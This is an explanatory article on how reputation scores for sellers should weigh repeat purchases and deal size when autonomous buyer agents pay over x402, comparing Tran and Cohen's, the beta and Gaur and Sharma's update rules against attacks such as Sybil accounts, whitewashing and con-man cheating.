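# Reputation systems for autonomous buyer agents: how repeat purchases and deal size should count

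## What does a buyer agent need from a reputation score?

A reputation system turns evidence of how market participants have behaved into scores, such as eBay's seller ratings, that others can check before dealing with a stranger. Since 2025, buyer agents have also used these systems. A buyer agent is software that chooses a seller and pays for a good or service on someone's behalf, often without anyone reviewing the individual purchase.

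Many designs for these scores borrow from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts an estimate after every success or failure. The agent keeps a rating for each seller and moves it a little after each purchase. The update size is the share of the remaining distance to the top score that one purchase covers. The designer must decide how much less one buyer's tenth purchase should count than a first purchase by a tenth buyer. A rule that shrinks the update for a buyer's later purchases is a repeat discount. The designer must also decide how the amount paid should affect the update size, and a rule that makes the update size grow with that amount is a value weight. The right choices depend on who reads the score and on how cheaply a dishonest seller can produce the purchases behind it.

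### Paying a stranger one cent

Most of these purchases are tiny. An agent might buy a stock quote or a weather forecast from a web service it has never used. The most common way to pay is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service inside the web request itself. *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), written for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, describes how it works. When the agent requests data, the server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", a price and an address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed authorisation for the amount. The server verifies the payment, broadcasts it to a blockchain and returns the data.

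The money is usually a stablecoin, a token that its issuer pegs to the dollar. Any agent with a funded wallet can pay any x402 service without opening an account with the seller, according to the documentation of Base, a blockchain network that runs on top of Ethereum. Card networks typically charge about 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent, so nobody can sensibly sell a one-cent quote by card. People do make payments that small over x402, where *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the stablecoin issuer Circle, found a median payment of one cent.

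### Why the agent has little but the seller's record to go on

The agent sees the quote only after paying for it. *x402 Leads the Market for Agents* (2026), a review by the directory APIs.io of the 124 x402 providers in its catalogue, found that almost none let an agent test a payment first. The buyer also cannot get the money back. Reppel and colleagues advertise x402 as free of chargebacks and disputes, which benefits sellers. By their comparison, a cardholder can contest a charge for up to 120 days.

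Courts will not hear a dispute over one cent. A well-known brand might reassure a human shopper, but Ramji and colleagues point out that software agents cannot efficiently use brand names, reviews or legal remedies. They also note that anyone can list a service in an open market under any description.

A market could pay someone to check the goods. On the Virtuals platform's Agent Commerce Protocol, the buyer's money stays in escrow until an evaluator agent has assessed the work, according to *SoK*, a survey of agent payments by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). Such checks make sense for a large job but not for a stock quote, because their fees and minimum amounts can reach a dollar, a hundred times the typical payment (Ramji and colleagues).

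That leaves the seller's past conduct, and here a buyer agent is worse off than a shopper on an established platform. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller who can either keep earning from a good reputation or cheat once, keep the proceeds and start again from a poor position, perhaps under a new name. A conventional platform's operator can exclude the cheat, keep the old record and demand business credentials. On an open blockchain, a new account costs next to nothing, so the main deterrent is the trade the seller loses while its new name has no record. In the model, that deterrent weakens as rebuilding a reputation gets faster. Large updates to the score therefore help a returning cheat as much as they help an honest newcomer find customers.

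A bad one-cent purchase hardly matters, but a reputation score becomes risky when an agent uses it to decide how much to spend. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) observe in *AgentValve* that if payments grow with a seller's reputation, nothing in the score itself limits the loss from a forged one.

### The private estimate and the public score

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, defines trust as one party's degree of confidence in another for a given purpose or decision. It defines reputation as the public's opinion of a person, group or organisation. The same seller can therefore deserve different amounts of trust from different buyers.

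A private estimate is one buyer's own rating of a seller, which that buyer uses for its next choice. A public score combines the reports or payments of many buyers and is used by buyers new to the seller. An agent could rely on its private estimates alone. Hoffman and colleagues count this as a defence against slander, since no outsider can then spread false complaints, but they add that it fails where the parties seldom meet, as in agent markets. For each buyer in Ramji and colleagues' data, there were on average 381 sellers that it had never paid but that other customers of its suppliers had paid.

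A public score can differ from buyer to buyer. Ramji and colleagues compute it separately for each buyer, starting from the sellers that buyer already pays and following other customers' payments outward from there. Fake accounts therefore have no effect on a buyer's ratings until they spend real money at a seller that buyer already uses. A buyer with no purchases gets no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start from a curated list. One payment is enough to give it a first set of ratings.

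A public score should be judged both by its accuracy and by how much it costs to manipulate. Hoffman and colleagues measure how accurately scores predict the quality of future dealings. Ramji and colleagues also measure the attack cost, which is the least money a dishonest seller must spend to reach a given place in a buyer's ranking. A score that gives every seller the same number is impossible to manipulate but doesn't help the buyer choose, and an accurate ranking stays accurate only until someone finds it worth manipulating. The attack cost matters much less for a private estimate, since the buyer made the purchases itself and knows that they happened.

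### Three sellers with a dollar each

Suppose three sellers offer the same service and every customer so far has been satisfied. Seller A has made 100 sales to one buyer, Seller B has made one sale to each of 100 buyers, and Seller C has made a single sale worth as much as all of B's together. If A and B charge one cent per sale, the three records look like this.

| Seller | Satisfied purchases | Different buyers | Money received | Average rating |
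|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | $1.00 | perfect |
| B | 100 | 100 | $1.00 | perfect |
| C | 1 | 1 | $1.00 | perfect |

The average rating cannot distinguish the three sellers. Gatta and colleagues separate a reputation's level (how favourable the evidence is) from its maturity (how much evidence there is), and they assume that demand rises with both. The three sellers have the same level, but which one has the most mature record depends on whether one counts purchases, buyers or dollars. A reputation system makes that choice when it sets its repeat discount and value weight.

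For its private estimate, A's only customer can draw on 100 successful purchases. It has no reason to suspect its own purchases, so later ones should count for less only because the hundredth success adds little to what the first 99 showed. Each of B's customers has only one purchase to go on, however popular B is. C's customer also has only one, but it has learned that C delivers when a dollar is at stake. The customers of A and B spent one cent per purchase, so they can't know this about A or B.

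For a newcomer reading the public score, A's long record may reflect one buyer with unusual needs, or a buyer that A controls. It still counts for something, because a customer who keeps coming back is presumably satisfied, and where nobody leaves ratings, repeat purchases may be the best sign of satisfaction. B's record looks stronger, provided its 100 buyers really are separate, because each took a chance on B and none regretted it. C's record shows that somebody risked a larger sum once. The newcomer would want that sale to count for more than a one-cent sale but not as much as 100 of them, and would also want to know whether C had simply paid itself the dollar.

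### How a seller can fake each record

A's buyer may be a friend engaged in ballot stuffing, which means conspiring with a seller to raise its score with praise. B's 100 buyers may be Sybil identities, accounts that look independent but belong to one party. C's single purchase may be a sham sale, a payment one party makes between its own accounts only to create a record of trade. On a blockchain, the payments in all three cases can be real. A seller who pays itself loses only the network's fee, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents on average. At one fee per payment, a forger could reproduce A's or B's record for about $1.70 and C's for less than two cents, because the dollar comes back.

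Sellers can also use honest sales to prepare a fraud. In a value imbalance attack, the seller earns a good score through many small sales and then cheats in a large one. A or B, for example, could use its hundred cents of sales to attract a fifty-dollar purchase and cheat on that. In re-entry, which Hoffman and colleagues call whitewashing, a seller escapes a bad score by opening a new account. They warn that a system is especially exposed if it records only complaints, since a newcomer then looks as good as a seller with years of decent service.

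### What an agent can read in late 2026

Large companies now support this trade. Representatives of Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe make up the technical steering committee of x402, according to API Evangelist, and BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) reported in June that Amazon's cloud business had adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. One alternative is the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, though Ramji and colleagues find that it carries far less money. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX also launched a marketplace where AI agents hire and pay one another on their own, as PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported.

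x402 moves the money and leaves open whom to pay. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) assigns that second job to registries of the kind that ERC-8004 describes. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed this Ethereum standard in August 2025. It provides for three public registries, one that lists agents, one for clients' ratings of them and one for independent checks of their work. De Rossi and colleagues wanted the strength of the safeguard to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis, so the idea that stakes should matter was there from the start. It applies to the choice of safeguard, however, and no rule makes a rating from a large purchase count for more.

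Singh (2026) reports in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, that the developers have withdrawn the registry of checks for rework. The other two registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and now exist on more than twenty networks. Any account can rate an agent except the agent's owner and operators. Singh also warns that owners can sell a registered identity along with its reputation, and that an update to the underlying model can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so last month's ratings may no longer be accurate.

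ERC-8004 has no official score. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the contract stores individual ratings, and whoever queries it chooses which reviewers and subject tags to include and receives an average. A reviewer can attach proof of an x402 payment to a rating, but Xiong and colleagues found that few ratings are backed by verifiable dealings. A buyer agent that reads the plain average would see perfect scores for sellers A, B and C.

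Curated lists are another source. Coinbase runs the x402 Bazaar, which the custody firm Fireblocks describes as a directory where agents discover paid services. Ramji and colleagues class it as a curated registry and doubt that human reviewers can keep pace with the number of services. Sellers may also write their own entries. According to API Evangelist, a server can describe its service in its 402 reply, and the companies that process x402 payments can build their catalogues from these descriptions.

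The payment record is public, so an agent can use it instead of ratings. It is free and covers every seller that has made a sale. A and B tie on number of payments, far ahead of C. B leads by a hundred to one on number of different payers, and all three sellers tie on total money received. Each measure also includes any payments a seller has made to itself.

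## How does a buyer agent change a seller's rating after each purchase?

*A Learning Algorithm for Agents in Electronic Marketplaces* (2002), by the University of Waterloo computer scientists Tran and Cohen, describes a routine that takes a buyer agent from collecting offers to revising its opinion of the seller it chose. Their 2004 paper, *Improving User Satisfaction in Agent-Based Electronic Marketplaces by Reputation Modelling*, adds a rule for setting the size of each update and a large simulation. The buyer relies only on its own estimates and never consults other buyers.

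### One purchase, step by step

The buyer announces what it needs, and sellers reply with prices. For each seller, the buyer keeps a reputation rating between −1 and 1, which starts at 0, and an estimate of the value it will get from a given good at a given price. In the 2004 version, sellers rated 0.5 or higher form the reputable set, and sellers rated −0.9 or lower form the disreputable set.

Among the reputable sellers that have made an offer, the buyer picks the one with the highest expected value. If no reputable seller has made an offer, it picks from those that are neither reputable nor disreputable. It sometimes explores by buying from a random seller outside the disreputable set. The chance of exploring starts at 1 and shrinks over time. Without exploration, a newcomer could rarely get a first sale once the buyer had found a few reputable sellers.

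After paying, the buyer examines the good and works out its value v from the quality q and the price p, for example as v = 3.5q − p. It then moves its expected value f part of the way towards what it received:

f ← f + α(v − f)

The learning rate α also starts at 1 and shrinks. This part is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In an example from Tran and Cohen, three reputable sellers offer a good at prices of 4, 5 and 4.5, and the buyer expects values of 6.15, 7.25 and 6.65 respectively. It buys from the most expensive seller. The good turns out to be worth 7.5, so with α at 0.8 the buyer raises its expected value from 7.25 to 7.45 and the seller's rating from 0.45 to 0.56.

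The buyer raises or lowers the seller's rating by comparing the good with the demanded value D, the least the buyer is willing to accept. An early version of the algorithm compared the good with the buyer's expectation instead. Tran (2004) explains in *Reputation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Economically-Motivated Agents in Electronic Market Environments* that this was a mistake, because a seller of consistently poor goods would always meet the buyer's low expectations and so enter the reputable set.

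### The size of the update

For a seller with a rating r of 0 or more, the buyer makes one of two changes:

- after a good purchase (v at least D): r ← r + μ(1 − r)
- after a bad purchase (v below D): r ← r + ν(1 − r), where ν is negative

If r is below 0, the buyer uses 1 + r in place of 1 − r. In the 2002 version μ and ν were constants. The 2004 version calculates them from how far the good exceeded or missed the demanded value:

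- μ = (v − D)/Δv, or 0.005 if that is larger
- ν = λ(v − D)/Δv

Δv is the gap between the best and the worst value any purchase could have. λ, the penalty factor, is above 1, so a bad purchase lowers the rating by more than an equally good one raises it. If an update would take the rating to −1 or below, the buyer sets it to −0.9 and moves the seller into the disreputable set.

In the simulation, the demanded value D is 100, Δv is 216 and λ is 3. A good of quality 45 at a price of 45 has a value of 112.5, so μ is about 0.058 and a new seller needs 12 such sales to become reputable. A seller that always delivers exactly the demanded value gets only the minimum μ of 0.005 and needs 139 sales. A purchase that falls slightly short lowers the rating only a little. For example, a good of quality 39 at a price of 39 misses the demanded value by 2.5, which gives a ν of about −0.03.

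Tran and Cohen acknowledge that they took the scheme from Yu and Singh's *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* (2000), which aimed to make reputations hard to build up but easy to tear down. Yu and Singh's agents also pass ratings on to their neighbours, a feature Tran and Cohen left out. Yu and Singh kept the update factors constant, so a slightly disappointing partner lost as much reputation as a very disappointing one. Tran and Cohen corrected this by making the factors, μ and ν, variable.

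### "Value" here does not mean the money at stake

Tran and Cohen write that a buyer should appreciate a transaction with higher value more than one with lower value. In their formulas, value means quality weighed against price, not the size of the deal, so a good purchase counts for less when the price is higher. For a good of quality 45, the weight μ is 0.127 at a price of 30 and 0.058 at a price of 45.

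After a bad purchase, a higher price increases the penalty only slightly. If the good has quality 1, ν is −1.35 for a buyer who paid 1 and −1.97 for a buyer who paid 45, so a price 45 times as high makes the penalty less than one and a half times as large.

In 2002 Tran and Cohen noted a proposal by Sung and Yuan that the size of an update should depend on the importance of the transaction, and they suggested making μ and ν variable for that reason. Tran (2009), in *Protecting buying agents in e-marketplaces by direct experience trust modelling*, still listed accounting for transaction importance as future work. In Tran's view, a buyer should not forget a betrayal in a million-dollar deal because the same seller has since behaved well in a few one-dollar deals. Gaur and Sharma's formula does take deal size into account.

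### What the simulation showed

Tran and Cohen simulated a market of 160 sellers and 120 buyers, in which each buyer made 5,000 purchases. Forty sellers were dishonest and lured buyers with goods of quality 45 before delivering goods of quality 1. Forty offered random quality between 32 and 42, and forty offered a constant quality of 39. The last forty started at quality 39 and improved their goods when they failed to sell. Half the buyers used the full algorithm, and the other half used reinforcement learning without reputation ratings.

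| Purchases per buyer | Learning only | Learning and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest sellers | 650 | 160 |
| Random quality | 937 | 622 |
| Constant quality | 1,196 | 790 |
| Improving quality | 2,217 | 3,428 |

After about 2,700 purchases the dishonest sellers earned nothing more from the buyers who kept ratings.

The ratings clearly helped, but probably mainly by steering buyers away from dishonest sellers during exploration, a narrower benefit than the table suggests. The exploration rate started at 1 and was repeatedly multiplied by 0.9997. If this happened once per purchase, a buyer explored, choosing a seller at random, in about 2,590 of its 5,000 purchases. A quarter of all sellers were dishonest, so about 647 of those random purchases would have gone to them. Buyers without ratings made 650 purchases from dishonest sellers, so they had evidently learned to avoid them when choosing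 deliberately and were cheated while exploring.

The main thing the ratings added, then, was a blacklist. The algorithm's history supports this reading. Tran reports that an early version kept a set of reputable sellers but no set of disreputable ones, and that dishonest sellers profited from its buyers throughout the test because the buyers kept returning to them when they explored.

The dishonest sellers also cheated without first building up a high rating, and a buyer that used ratings stopped buying from each of them after only four purchases on average. A seller that does build up a high rating first is much harder to deal with.

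### A trusted seller can cheat three times

A seller can reach a rating of 0.95 with about fifty sales of quality 45 at a price of 45. Suppose it then delivers quality 1 at the same price. The good's value is −41.5, which is 141.5 below what the buyer demands, so ν is −1.97. This is a large penalty on a scale from −1 to 1, but the buyer multiplies it by 1 − r, which is only 0.05, so the rating falls to about 0.85.

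A second cheat lowers the seller's rating to 0.56. The seller leaves the reputable set only after the third, which lowers its rating to −0.30, and a fourth would make it disreputable. A newcomer that makes the same bad delivery on its first sale drops to −0.9, and the buyer never returns. So the most trusted sellers get the smallest penalties. A seller can also cancel one cheat with 19 more good sales.

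The expected value offers some protection. With α at its minimum of 0.1, one cheat lowers it from 112.5 to 97.1, and the buyer may place its next order with another reputable seller. However, the buyer keeps a separate expected value for each price, so the seller can then offer a price of 44, where the cheat hasn't lowered the expected value.

Multiplying by 1 − r nearly cancels the distinction between mild and severe failures that Tran and Cohen introduced. One can defend the leniency because a single failure after fifty successes is more likely to be an accident than a stranger's failure on its first sale, but quality 1 at full price hardly looks like an accident.

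The weakness goes back to Yu and Singh. Their formula for a defection by a trusted partner looks different, but the drop is again proportional to 1 − r as long as the rating is at least as large as the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, each defection doubles the gap between the rating and 1, so a rating of 0.95 falls to 0.90, then 0.80, then 0.60.

Suppose the buyer instead made the penalty proportional to r, with r ← r + νr. With ν at −1.97, one cheat would drop the seller rated 0.95 to −0.92, and the seller would lose the buyer. Even without the penalty factor, the rating would fall to 0.33, and the seller would need 44 good sales to get back to 0.95.

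Under this rule, a seller with a rating of 0 receives no penalty, so a newcomer could cheat without lowering its rating. The buyer could avoid that by using 1 + r, the distance to the bottom of the scale, for all bad purchases, as Tran and Cohen do for negative ratings. An honest seller's rating would still fall sharply after one serious failure.

### Does a careful penalty factor solve this?

Tran proved that a buyer can limit what a dishonest seller costs it. Tran measures a loss as the amount by which a good falls short of the demanded value, and a gain as the amount by which it exceeds it. The buyer is cautious if its penalty factor satisfies

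λ > Δv/(vmax − D)

where vmax is the best possible value of a purchase. In the 2004 simulation the limit works out at 3.06, so the buyers there, with a factor of 3, fell just short of it.

The proof has two steps. If a seller cheats a cautious buyer and then wants its old rating back, it must give the buyer a larger gain than the loss it caused. Alternating between good and bad deliveries therefore leaves the buyer better off. The most harmful seller must then be one that cheats without pause until it reaches the disreputable set, and Tran shows that the total loss up to that point is less than

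|θ|(vmax − D)/(1 + θ) + (D − vmin)

where θ is the threshold of the disreputable set and vmin the worst possible value. If D lies halfway between the best and worst values and θ is −0.8, the limit equals five of the worst possible purchases. With the settings of the 2004 simulation, it would be a little more than five.

This doesn't stop the seller with the rating of 0.95, because the proof assumes that the cheating starts at a rating of 0. Tran's first step covers a seller that starts higher by crediting it with its earlier good behaviour. In the example, about fifty good sales gave the buyer total gains of 625 and the four cheats cost it 566, so by this accounting the buyer hasn't lost overall. But it could have had the same gains from an honest seller without the losses.

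The proof also leaves out the minimum μ of 0.005. Because of this minimum, a seller's rating rises slightly even when it delivers exactly the demanded value and the buyer gains nothing. After about 220 such sales, the rating has recovered from one cheat and the seller can cheat again. The seller can repeat this forever, so the buyer's total loss has no limit. The loss per purchase is small, at about 0.64 against a demanded value of 100.

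The limit applies to each seller account separately, which is a more serious problem for open payment networks. A blacklisted seller can re-enter under a new account with a rating of 0, and a buyer that explores will eventually try it, so a limit of five bad purchases per account is a weak guarantee.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

The main alternative is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the chance that a seller's next delivery will be good from the number of good outcomes g and bad outcomes b so far:

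(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a probability. A seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one gets a rating of 0.8, and a seller with no record gets 0.5. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same estimate becomes (g − b)/(g + b + 2).

Jøsang and Ismail designed this as a public score. A central service collects reports from all buyers and adds up the counts. Each report can also carry a weight, which they suggest could increase with the size of the transaction, so that trivial deals cannot sway the score.

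The three sellers from the previous section each have a perfect record and a dollar in total sales. Without weights, Seller A (100 sales to one buyer) and Seller B (one sale to each of 100 buyers) both get 0.98 on the scale from −1 to 1, while Seller C (a single one-dollar sale) gets 0.33. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the reports are independent, but adding them up gives the same result for ten reports from one buyer as for one report from each of ten buyers.

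When a buyer uses the beta formula for its own private estimate of a seller, later purchases count for much less than early ones. The first good purchase raises the rating by 0.33 and the tenth by 0.015, one twenty-second as much. Under Tran and Cohen's rule, with μ at 0.058, the tenth still adds more than half as much as the first. Under both methods, the increases shrink as the buyer's evidence about the seller accumulates, whoever supplied it, and neither method explicitly discounts repeat purchases.

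Neither approach discounts old evidence. The plain beta formula gives every outcome the same weight regardless of its age, which amounts to assuming that a partner's behaviour never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Tran and Cohen's rating r doesn't fade with time either. As long as r stays above 0, each good purchase multiplies 1 − r by a number below 1 and each bad one multiplies it by a number above 1, so the order of purchases makes no difference. An old cheat therefore counts as much as a recent one until the seller has made up for it with good sales.

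Jøsang and Ismail offer a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 to reduce the weight of old evidence. The service multiplies the old counts by this factor whenever a new report arrives. The table shows what happens under each rule when a seller with about fifty good sales starts to cheat. The Yu and Singh row starts from the same rating of 0.95 and uses a penalty of 0.5.

| Rule | Before | One cheat | Two cheats | Three cheats |
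|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen, 2004 settings | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 | −0.30 |
| Yu and Singh | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Penalty proportional to r, no penalty factor | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Beta, nothing forgotten | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Beta, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The score changes least under the plain beta formula, because three bad outcomes count for little against fifty good ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score drops much faster. But no seller can then score above 0.83, however long it behaves well, and a cheating seller's bad record fades just as quickly once it stops cheating.

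### The con-man pattern

A seller who cheats only occasionally can exploit these rating rules. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) describes a con-man who cooperates a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. In its example, an eBay seller ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a high score.

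They ran this pattern for 400 interactions against three rating systems. Yu and Singh's rule used a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.5, ten times as large, but con-men who cooperated more than ten times per cheat still ended up looking trustworthy. Regret, which averages past outcomes with more weight on recent ones, settled at 0.66 for a con-man who cheated after every five good deals and at 0.95 for one who waited for forty. FIRE, which discounts old outcomes more steeply, reacted more strongly to each cheat, but its rating of the con-man who waited for forty never fell below 0.74.

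These tests show how ratings move but not how much a buyer would lose, because the two agents kept dealing with each other whatever the rating was. The model has no deal amounts, so it treats all deals as equally large, even though the con-man is supposed to wait for a high-risk deal before he cheats. Kerr and Cohen also tested rating systems against planned attacks.

In their 2010 technical report *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White proved that a con-man can exploit Yu and Singh's rule, Regret, FIRE and beta-type models indefinitely, whatever their settings. He has to know the reward and the penalty in Yu and Singh's rule to time his cheats, but he doesn't need to know anything to exploit a beta-type model.

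Tran and Cohen's rule was not among those tested, but the earlier figures suggest that a seller could cheat on every twentieth sale and stay near the top indefinitely, because 19 good sales at quality 45 make up for one cheat.

To remedy this, Salehi-Abari and White propose that each time a seller cheats, the buyer agent shrinks the reward for later good behaviour and enlarges the penalty for the next cheat. If a seller with a rating of 0.95 cheats for the first time, the reward falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the penalty grows from 0.5 to about 0.67. In their simulation, this exposed the con-man at every cheating frequency they tried, although it took longer when he cheated less often. After 400 interactions with a con-man who cheated once per twenty good deals, the reward was almost zero and the penalty was close to 1.

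Good behaviour slowly restores the reward, but the formulas never reduce the penalty, which is harsh on sellers that fail by accident. A web service that returns an error on one request in twenty-one because its server is overloaded has the same record as the con-man. A buyer that pays one cent per request might be happy with that service, but under this rule the buyer would eventually rate it as untrustworthy.

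## How can one formula both discount repeat purchases and reward large deals?

Neither Tran and Cohen's rule nor the beta formula has a repeat discount, and only the beta formula allows a value weight. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) uses both a repeat discount and a value weight to set the size of each reputation update. Its buyer agent follows a routine much like Tran and Cohen's.

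Ratings run from 0 to 1, and new sellers start at 0. Each buyer sets a threshold at which a seller becomes reputable, between 0.4 and 0.5 in the examples, and a lower threshold, between 0.15 and 0.25. The buyer stops dealing with sellers whose ratings fall to the lower threshold, and immediately blacklists a new seller that cheats before rising above it.

### The formulas

The buyer makes one of two changes to a seller's rating r:

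- after a satisfactory purchase: r ← r + μ(1 − r), where μ = η/(1 + β)
- after an unsatisfactory one: r ← r − ξ(1 − r), where ξ = γη/(1 + β)

The value weight is η, which depends on the price x:

η = 1 − e^(−λx)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.001 in the worked examples. Gaur and Sharma set e to 1.01 instead of Euler's number, 2.718, which makes η grow slowly. A purchase of 100 covers 0.1 per cent of the remaining distance to the top score, one of 5,000 covers about 5 per cent, one of 20,000 covers 18 per cent and one of about 70,000 covers half. With Euler's number, a purchase of 5,000 would cover 99 per cent.

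The repeat discount β is 0 at a buyer's first purchase from a seller and rises by 0.001 with each further purchase from that seller. The penalty factor γ is above 1, as in Tran and Cohen's rule.

Gaur and Sharma work through a seller with a rating of 0.37 and a purchase of 20,000, with γ at 2.

| Outcome | First purchase by this buyer (β = 0) | After 500 purchases (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 0.484 | 0.446 |
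| Unsatisfactory | 0.143 | 0.218 |

The buyer then blends its own rating with what other buyers report:

overall rating = α × own rating + (1 − α) × others' rating

The weight α starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each purchase from the seller, so after 100 purchases the buyer ignores other people's opinions. The overall rating becomes the starting point for the next update.

An earlier version of this formula appears in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013), a 2010 conference paper posted online three years later. It already had α and β but used a different value weight, η = 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), with e here meaning Euler's number. Under that formula, a purchase of 100 has a weight of 0.52 and a purchase of 2,500 a weight of 0.92, so 25 times the money has less than twice the effect. Even a purchase worth nothing would have a weight of 0.5.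 The change in rating was also proportional to r, so a seller with a rating of 0 could never rise. In Gaur and Sharma's 2011 version, the change is proportional to 1 − r, and η starts at 0 and grows almost in proportion to the price over most of the range.

### The tenth purchase counts 99 per cent as much as the first

The repeat discount grows very slowly. At the tenth purchase β is 0.009, so the purchase counts 99.1 per cent as much as a first purchase at the same price. One buyer's first 100 purchases together count as much as about 95 first purchases, and its first 500 count as much as about 406. A purchase counts half as much as a first purchase only when the buyer has already made 1,000 others.

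This depends almost entirely on the 0.001, which Gaur and Sharma offer only as an example of a small step. In one example in the 2010 paper, β rises by 0.1 per purchase instead. At that rate the tenth purchase counts 53 per cent as much as the first, and 500 purchases count as about 40. The two rates differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither paper justifies its choice.

The discount also applies to bad purchases, which reduces the penalty for cheating a loyal customer. In the table above, cheating a first-time buyer lowers the seller's rating by 0.227, while cheating a buyer with 500 previous purchases lowers it by 0.152, a third less. This is hard to justify. If the discount is meant to stop friendly buyers from inflating the score, only their good reports are a concern, since a friend has no reason to file bad ones.

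A designer could drop 1 + β from the formula for ξ and keep it in the formula for μ. The seller would then lose the same 0.227 for cheating either way. After 500 purchases the penalty would be three times the reward instead of twice, so a seller who cheated an old customer would need longer to win it back.

### The discount protects the wrong score

Gaur and Sharma justify β by a convention that reputation earned from different buyers matters more than reputation earned from one buyer's repeated purchases. They present it as a way to limit collusion between a buyer and a seller. Collusion is a concern for the public score, but each buyer applies β to its own purchases when it computes its private estimate, and it knows those purchases were real. A colluding buyer can ignore the formula and report a rating of 0.95 without buying anything. In Gaur and Sharma's own example of ballot stuffing,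 the dishonest reports are between 0.93 and 0.95.

The way buyers combine their reports makes this worse. *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers*, the companion paper by Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2012), uses a weighted average. Of the three sellers with a dollar of sales each, A made 100 one-cent sales to one buyer, B made a one-cent sale to each of 100 buyers, and C made a single one-dollar sale. Suppose a first one-cent purchase earns a seller a rating of u, and customers report their ratings honestly.

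| Seller | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | one report of about 95u | about 95u |
| B | 100 reports of u | u |
| C | one report of about 100u | about 100u |

So B, the seller with a hundred separate customers, gets by far the lowest score, because the average of many small ratings is small no matter how many buyers gave them. Gaur and colleagues do require a minimum number of advisers before a buyer trusts the average, but the minimum in their example is two, so A would need only one more regular customer.

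To reward sellers for having many different buyers, the formula for the public score would have to add up the buyers' evidence instead of averaging it, and it would have to include the discount for repeat purchases. Jøsang and Ismail's system adds up the evidence but doesn't discount repeat purchases.

### α and β pull in opposite directions

β reduces the weight of a buyer's later purchases, and α increases it. The effect of one purchase on the overall rating depends on α/(1 + β).

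| Earlier purchases from the seller | α | 1/(1 + β) | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.991 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.952 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A buyer's first purchase has no weight, because α is 0 and the overall rating comes entirely from other buyers. The weight then grows for a hundred purchases before the discount starts to show. So for nearly every buyer, the framework as a whole increases the weight of repeat purchases instead of discounting them.

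α is useful because a buyer with plenty of experience of a seller has little need of others' reports, and collecting them takes messages and time. Gaur and Sharma show that false praise does less harm as α rises. Dishonest reports lift a seller's rating from 0.53 to 0.86 after 20 purchases and from 0.51 to 0.62 after 75, but have no effect after 100.

New buyers have no such protection, though, and they are the ones who need a public score. Suppose colluders keep the rating a seller gets from other buyers at 0.95, and the seller cheats one honest buyer on every purchase of 20,000. Each time, the buyer lowers its own rating of the seller a little, and the colluders' praise then brings the overall rating most of the way back up. With γ at 2, the overall rating is still above 0.9 after 60 frauds in a row. It drops below 0.45, one of the thresholds in the examples, at about the 87th, when the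 buyer has spent 1.7 million. The rule that blacklists a new seller at its first cheat doesn't help, because it covers only sellers that haven't yet passed the lower threshold, and the colluders' rating of 0.95 takes this seller well past it.

A buyer could avoid much of this by starting α higher or by raising it faster after a bad purchase than after a good one. Gaur and Sharma let experts on the goods set the rate.

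### A small disappointment costs as much as a total fraud

To score an offer, the buyer states in words how important price, quality, delivery time and service are to it, and turns these words into numbers with fuzzy arithmetic, which represents a vague term as a range. It scores the delivered good in the same way, and counts the purchase as satisfactory if the good scores higher than the offer and unsatisfactory if it scores lower.

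The update depends only on whether the good scores above or below what the buyer expected, not on the size of the gap. In one of the examples, a buyer pays 6,750 for a good that scores 10.87 against an expected 11.65, a shortfall of about 7 per cent. The buyer's own rating of the seller falls from 0.51 to 0.419. It would have fallen to the same 0.419 if the seller had taken the money and delivered nothing.

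Tran and Cohen's 2004 rule had already corrected this fault in Yu and Singh's scheme. The Delhi formula added a weight for price but dropped the weight for quality. A designer could include both, for example by multiplying η by the size of the shortfall. *DRF* (2025), a framework that filters language-model agents by reputation, still uses the same kind of update, a coefficient times 1 − r, but where Gaur and Sharma use the price, it uses a score for how well the agent did its task.

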